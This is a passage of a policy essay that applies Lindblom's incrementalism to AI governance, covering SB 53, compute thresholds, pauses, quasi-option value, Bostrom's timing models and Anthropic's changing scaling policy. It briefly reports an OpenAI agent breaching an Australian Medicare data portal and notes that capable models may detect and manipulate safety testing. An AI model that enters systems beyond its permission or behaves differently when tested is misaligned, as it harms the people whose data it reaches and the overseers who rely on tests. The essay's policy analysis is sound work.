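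However, the department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with the annual report, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Every correction therefore needs a new bill, which companies can fight as they fought the old one. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* examined four other AI frameworks and found that none specified what information should lead to a change. The paper said this was not necessarily a defect, since nobody can list every contingency in advance. But officials who do not have to act on any particular finding can put off acting indefinitely.

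Even the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which defends SB 53, says the law's value will depend partly on whether the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier". There are signs that California will keep taking steps. In November 2026, before the first review was due, the state released what *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

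Finding a better measure is harder than lowering the number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan is willing to work on shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Companies could make their models much more capable by improving that stage, and the measured loss would not change.

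Treaties that limit computation have the same weakness. The limit of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so it would cover many models that the law doesn't. But if the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would fall below the treaty's limit in a little over four years. The draft treaty's restriction on research into efficient training would slow this down, but it is a much more intrusive rule. A government that relies on small steps avoids that intrusion but has to revise its threshold more often.

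### Whether governments hear about their mistakes

Lindblom noted in 1979 that governments could practice incrementalism better by watching results more closely. As *Trust but Verify* describes it, SB 53 is meant to help them do this. Governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait, so the law makes companies produce evidence for later policy and lets public bodies check it.

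That plan works only if policymakers get the evidence. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A government that revised its rules every quarter would have made its next revision without knowing about the breach.

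This was a reporting failure, and governments can fix it with a small measure, a deadline for notifying anyone whose systems an AI agent has entered. SB 53 might not have helped. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the incidents it covers include some that kill people, some in which a developer loses control of a model, and some in which a model deceives people outside testing. A breach with minor effects could fall outside those categories, even though minor incidents are the ones governments can learn from with the least harm. A report to California also would not necessarily reach Australia.

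In the second case, a government has information but does not share it. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the arrangement worked.

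The government reversed itself within 19 days, faster than most legislatures could act. Officials may have good reasons to keep some test results secret, since details of a vulnerability can help an attacker. But if the framework itself is secret, nobody else can judge whether the withdrawal or the return was a mistake. Lindblom relied on outside groups to notice what officials overlooked, and they cannot do this without knowing what officials decided and why.

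Rare accidents would be hard to learn from even with perfect reporting. If a rule cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, the chance of ten years with no accident rises only from 82 to 90 percent. The government would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the rule worked from ten years without an accident. It would have to study near misses and test results instead, and interpreting those requires some theory of how accidents happen. Lindblom had hoped that comparing similar policies would let officials manage with less theory.

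### People with no seat at the table

Lindblom expected almost every important interest to have a "watchdog" that would defend it when others neglected it. Etzioni objected that bargaining reflects the strength of the parties, so people who are poor or unorganized count for too little. Lindblom himself later argued that business has power over governments, and that power puts AI companies in a strong bargaining position.

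People abroad are in a weaker position. Australians whose records were in the Medicare portal cannot vote in California or Washington, where officials make most of the rules for OpenAI. Their own government can complain, restrict the company's products or negotiate, but it needs to know what happened first. *Assessing incrementalism* points out that Lindblom took the American political system, with its national focus and broad agreement on values, as his model. That model fits AI poorly, because one country's small steps can impose risks on people in all the others.

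Future people have no government to complain for them, and they cannot bargain, vote, sue or withhold the agreement that Lindblom used as the test of a good policy. In his highway example, the churchmen arrived years late but could still do something about empty pews. Future people will also arrive late, and some of the decisions that affect them may be final by then. Living people can speak for them, but nobody can check whether these advocates represent them correctly, or vote the advocates out on their behalf.

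A central authority would not necessarily do better. Its officials would answer to living voters or governments and would know no more than anyone else about what future people will want. The treaty coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would be led by the United States and China, so people in smaller countries would depend on two governments they did not choose. Central planners can also neglect an interest more thoroughly than competing agencies would, because no rival agency has the job of objecting.

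Governments can instead appoint someone to defend the interests missing from the bargaining. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can make recommendations and publish criticism but cannot block a decision. An AI regulator could appoint someone similar and give foreign governments a right to be consulted. Lindblom favored small steps like these, but the parties already bargaining would have to agree to them, and those parties have little to gain from another critic.

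## Small steps when a mistake cannot be undone

Lindblom's official can risk being wrong because a later step can correct the mistake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that this fails for a disaster that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. People learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by living through many of them, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Bostrom concluded that governments must foresee such disasters, act decisively to prevent them, and accept the sacrifices this requires. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he added that people are unsure what they ought to value, so they should protect their ability to find out and change course.

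The objection does not cover most AI policy. A bad rule on hiring software can hurt people, but regulators can amend it. Bostrom's alternative, early action, depends on foresight, and Lindblom's best argument was that officials have little of it. Where trial and error fails for some danger, planning may fail too.

In *No Moral Nukes*, a 1980 article on nuclear power, the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that trial and error is suitable only if the errors will be small and people can recognize and correct them at once. Slow leaks of radioactive waste can fail the second condition because the illness they cause may not appear for decades. In *Political Theory and Public Policy* (1982), Goodin extended the criticism to incrementalism in general, arguing that small steps mislead officials when harm arrives late or only after a threshold. Without a theory of the problem, officials cannot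 tell a safe policy from a dangerous one whose harm has not yet appeared.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A driver who cannot see the edge has to stop, because slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour is not enough. The comparison holds only if the edge is close and stopping is safe, and people who oppose a pause dispute both.

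### Small steps in law and small steps in technology

Suppose companies release a stronger model every two months and a legislature amends its AI law once a year. Each amendment is small, but six new models come out between amendments. Lindblom's point about frequent small steps applies to the companies too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies had to slow down so that risk prevention could keep up.

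Whether a pause is a large step therefore depends on the baseline. It is a drastic change from current law, since it forbids something companies are now allowed to do, but a small change from current technology, because next year's models would be much like this year's.

Lindblom's own reasoning supports the second baseline. He preferred small changes because officials know something about conditions close to the present. That reason concerns the conditions a policy produces and has little to do with how much of a statute it rewrites. Nobody has experience with AI systems far beyond today's, so a government that leaves its law alone while companies build them is moving away from the conditions its officials know about.

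But other things would change during a pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI would advance explosively once the pause ended. A pause could also cause a recession, and enforcing it could require a powerful control apparatus. An incrementalist can fairly object to those changes, but needing no vote does not make the absence of a rule a small step.

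David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they find out, changing it is slow and expensive because jobs, factories and habits depend on it. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He wanted societies to prefer technologies they could still alter cheaply after finding a mistake, which is close to Lindblom's view.

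Both sides of the AI debate can use Collingridge's dilemma. An early limit on the most capable models takes effect before hospitals and offices depend on them, but also when regulators know least about what to limit.

### What a delay is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out part of the answer in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Their example was a natural area that someone might develop. The owner can preserve it this year and still build on it next year, but cannot restore it after building. If better information will arrive in the meantime, waiting has an extra benefit, called quasi-option value, even for an owner who does not mind taking risks.

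Suppose a government can either allow a project that has a 0.95 probability of gaining 10 and a 0.05 probability of permanently losing 100, or wait and lose 1. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of AI risk.

| Case | Proceed now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Loss is permanent, and waiting reveals whether the project is safe | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Loss is permanent, and waiting teaches nothing | 4.5 | 3.5 |
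| Government can repair the harm for a total loss of 5, and waiting reveals whether the project is safe | 9.25 | 8.5 |

Proceeding now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the project looks worthwhile. But if waiting reveals whether the project is safe, the government can go ahead only when it is, which is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 after subtracting 1 for the delay. If waiting reveals nothing, the government faces the same gamble later, and the delay reduces its value to 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. The quasi-option value is the difference, 8.5 − 3.5 = 5, and a pause has it only if someone learns something in the meantime.

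In the third case, proceeding is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25, which is more than waiting is worth. Lindblom's method suits problems like this one, where policymakers lose less by trying a policy than by studying it first.

Now suppose the loss is permanent and waiting does reveal the truth, but the delay may become a permanent ban. A ban is worth 0, before subtracting 1 for the delay. If the chance of a ban is *q*, waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × 9.5 − 1, and proceeding is better once *q* exceeds about 42 percent. Opponents of a pause therefore have a serious argument if they can show that pauses usually become bans.

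Waiting can be the better choice even if the test is imperfect. If the test catches half of the dangerous cases and never gives a false alarm, waiting is worth 6, compared with 4.5 for proceeding. But a weaker test makes waiting more vulnerable to political mistakes, because proceeding becomes the better choice once the chance of a ban exceeds about 21 percent.

The result also depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss were above 210 instead of 100, even a delay certain to become a permanent ban would be better than proceeding at once. Relative to a gain of 10, people who count the lives of future generations would put the loss from extinction far above 210, though those who count only people now alive may not.

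### Wildavsky and the cost of forbidding trials

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked the idea that nobody should try anything until they can show it is harmless, which he called "trial without error". People who are not allowed to make errors learn little, and they also lose safety, because the same technology often causes some harms and prevents others. A vaccine injures a few people and protects many more. Wildavsky wanted societies to prevent the dangers they could predict well and to rely on resilience for the rest.

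Stronger AI could be a case of this. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a pause would delay those cures. Pause advocates can answer that Wildavsky's argument works only if somebody survives the error and learns from it, and that most trials would remain legal, since even the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let people keep using existing models. This is a good answer about extinction, but the delayed cures would still be a loss.

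People can also learn from tests and near misses, without a disaster. Airlines study incidents in which nobody died, and AI companies can test a model in a closed setting before releasing it. This weakens Bostrom's claim that there is no opportunity to learn. But a capable model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and gives this as a reason the company cannot guarantee that it will always meet its own recommendations on sabotage. And near misses help only if small failures come before large ones.

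Another reply to calls for a pause is that development would continue abroad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could shift AI development to the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety research.

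In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) responds on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The pause is therefore a trial that the government can reverse. The plan still carries a risk, because Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead.

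### Bostrom on waiting too long

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and aging. He counts only the interests of people now alive. If they have 40 years left on average and a successful launch would give them 1,400, launching at once raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

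That comparison is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk, but some of them die in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent. If research halves it every year, the paper's formula gives a best delay of about two and a half years, when the risk has fallen to 3.4 percent. If research removes only a tenth of the risk each year, the best delay is about eight months, when the risk is still near 19 percent. Waiting does little good when research is slow, as in the invented example where waiting taught nothing.

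A later model adds safety tests. The best plan is then to let the results determine the launch date, which comes sooner if the system passes and later if it keeps failing. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore tends to favor moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

Bostrom lists a permanent ban, or "permaban", among the ways a pause could go wrong, without giving it a probability. Each time the launch date arrived, officials might decide to wait a little longer, and their successors might have their own reasons for delay. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this. The danger is greatest when one dominant power or international body controls the timing, and a strict treaty would create such a body.

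Pause advocates can reply that a later government can lift a ban, while nobody can reverse extinction. They can also point out that Scher and colleagues' treaty has regular reviews. People could therefore end a pause, but they might not. A fixed end date would help, but development would then restart even if nobody had solved the problem.

Critics also reject the way *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts harms. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls its position accelerationist and abhorrent. A commenter on the LessWrong version said that the paper assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote its conclusions in support of speed anyway. Bostrom replied that the view the paper examines may be one component of a more plausible view. In 2002 he had noted that counting future generations multiplies the harm of extinction. He leaves those generations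 out of the 2026 paper and writes that it does not by itself support any particular policy, so the paper does not answer his 2002 argument.

### Precautions first, then experiments

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse studied how the United States had regulated dangerous technologies, including toxic chemicals, nuclear reactors and genetic engineering, to look for a way to combine caution with learning. They found that regulators did best when they guarded against the worst plausible outcomes at the start, tested the worries they could not settle by argument, and then relaxed or tightened the rules.

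Genetic engineering is the clearest example. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next February and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health banned the most worrying experiments and required containment for others. Researchers then tested a bad case in a secure laboratory by putting the DNA of a virus that causes tumors in mice into bacteria. They found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself. The agency loosened its rules as results like this came in.

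The halt lasted less than a year and did not become a ban. People learned from it by designing safeguards during the halt and doing experiments afterward to check their fears. AI companies are in a harder position because the biologists belonged to a fairly small profession, commercial competition had barely begun, and they could contain bacteria in a way that nobody can contain a model after someone has copied it.

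### Anthropic's promise to pause

A conditional pause is an attempt to apply the same approach to AI. Developers or governments agree in advance to stop work if a specified test result or event occurs, and continue until then. This slows development little if the danger never appears, and it avoids arguments about the rule during an emergency.

Anthropic adopted a commitment of this kind in September 2023. Its policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready. An escape clause let it loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, and a later version broadened the clause to cover cases where competitors lacked equivalent safeguards.

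In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its new policy, Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

It had also proved hard to tell whether the trigger had been met. Anthropic (2026) said that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, calls this the "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic had turned on stronger protections in May 2025 as a precaution, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence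 that they were necessary.

Anyone who writes a conditional pause has to decide what happens when nobody can show whether the risk is high or low. If a company must stop whenever it cannot show that the risk is low, it may stop for years over a false alarm. If it stops only when someone shows that the risk is high, the proof may come too late. When a pause would hurt the company, it also has a reason to deny that it has met the conditions for one. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's risk assessments had come under this kind of pressure.

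Other parts of the policy worked. It led Anthropic to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. This took coordinated work across the company, and Karnofsky doubts it would have happened without a policy like this one. So Anthropic kept its promise to add safeguards when they were feasible, but it dropped the promise to stop before that promise was tested.

Anthropic still commits to delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It also commits to delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it cannot yet match them. Neither commitment helps much in a close race that includes a careless competitor. Bostrom writes that it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead amounts to a few months.

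Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. On balance they still prefer the new policy, because they never expected Anthropic to pause and think it is better to admit this. But they add that if the problem is competition, the company should push harder for regulation. One company's broken promise is weak evidence about how well a law that also binds its competitors would work.

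### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei proposed such a law in November 2026. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk. To limit the pace of development, it would also make a company that trained a significantly more capable model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

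The wait avoids part of the grey zone because it begins when a company finishes a stronger model, whether or not anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. It also limits the risk of a permanent ban, since it ends unless the agency acts. An incrementalist could support it as a small step, because officials can lengthen or shorten the wait after seeing how it works. The rule would not bind Chinese companies, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports Amodei's answer that the United States has a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

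The delay would probably be short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and estimated that superintelligence would arrive about four months later. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. Lifland, whose group built the AI Futures model, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates rely on the same model, so they are not independent, and Lifland calls the uncertainty high. Still, both are well below the extra "year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

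Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a new model in its own research. Gould and Bostock estimate that the wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days if it applied in the same way. Lifland welcomes it partly as practice. The wait can show whether a company can hold a new model back like this and what the company loses by doing so.

Two or three months may also be too short to learn whether a model is safe. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models help people do dangerous biological work, and the results remained ambiguous. Anthropic also found that stronger models become available before such studies finish. Under Amodei's plan, the agency could extend the wait until a study was complete, but it would have to be willing to do so while the evidence was still unclear.
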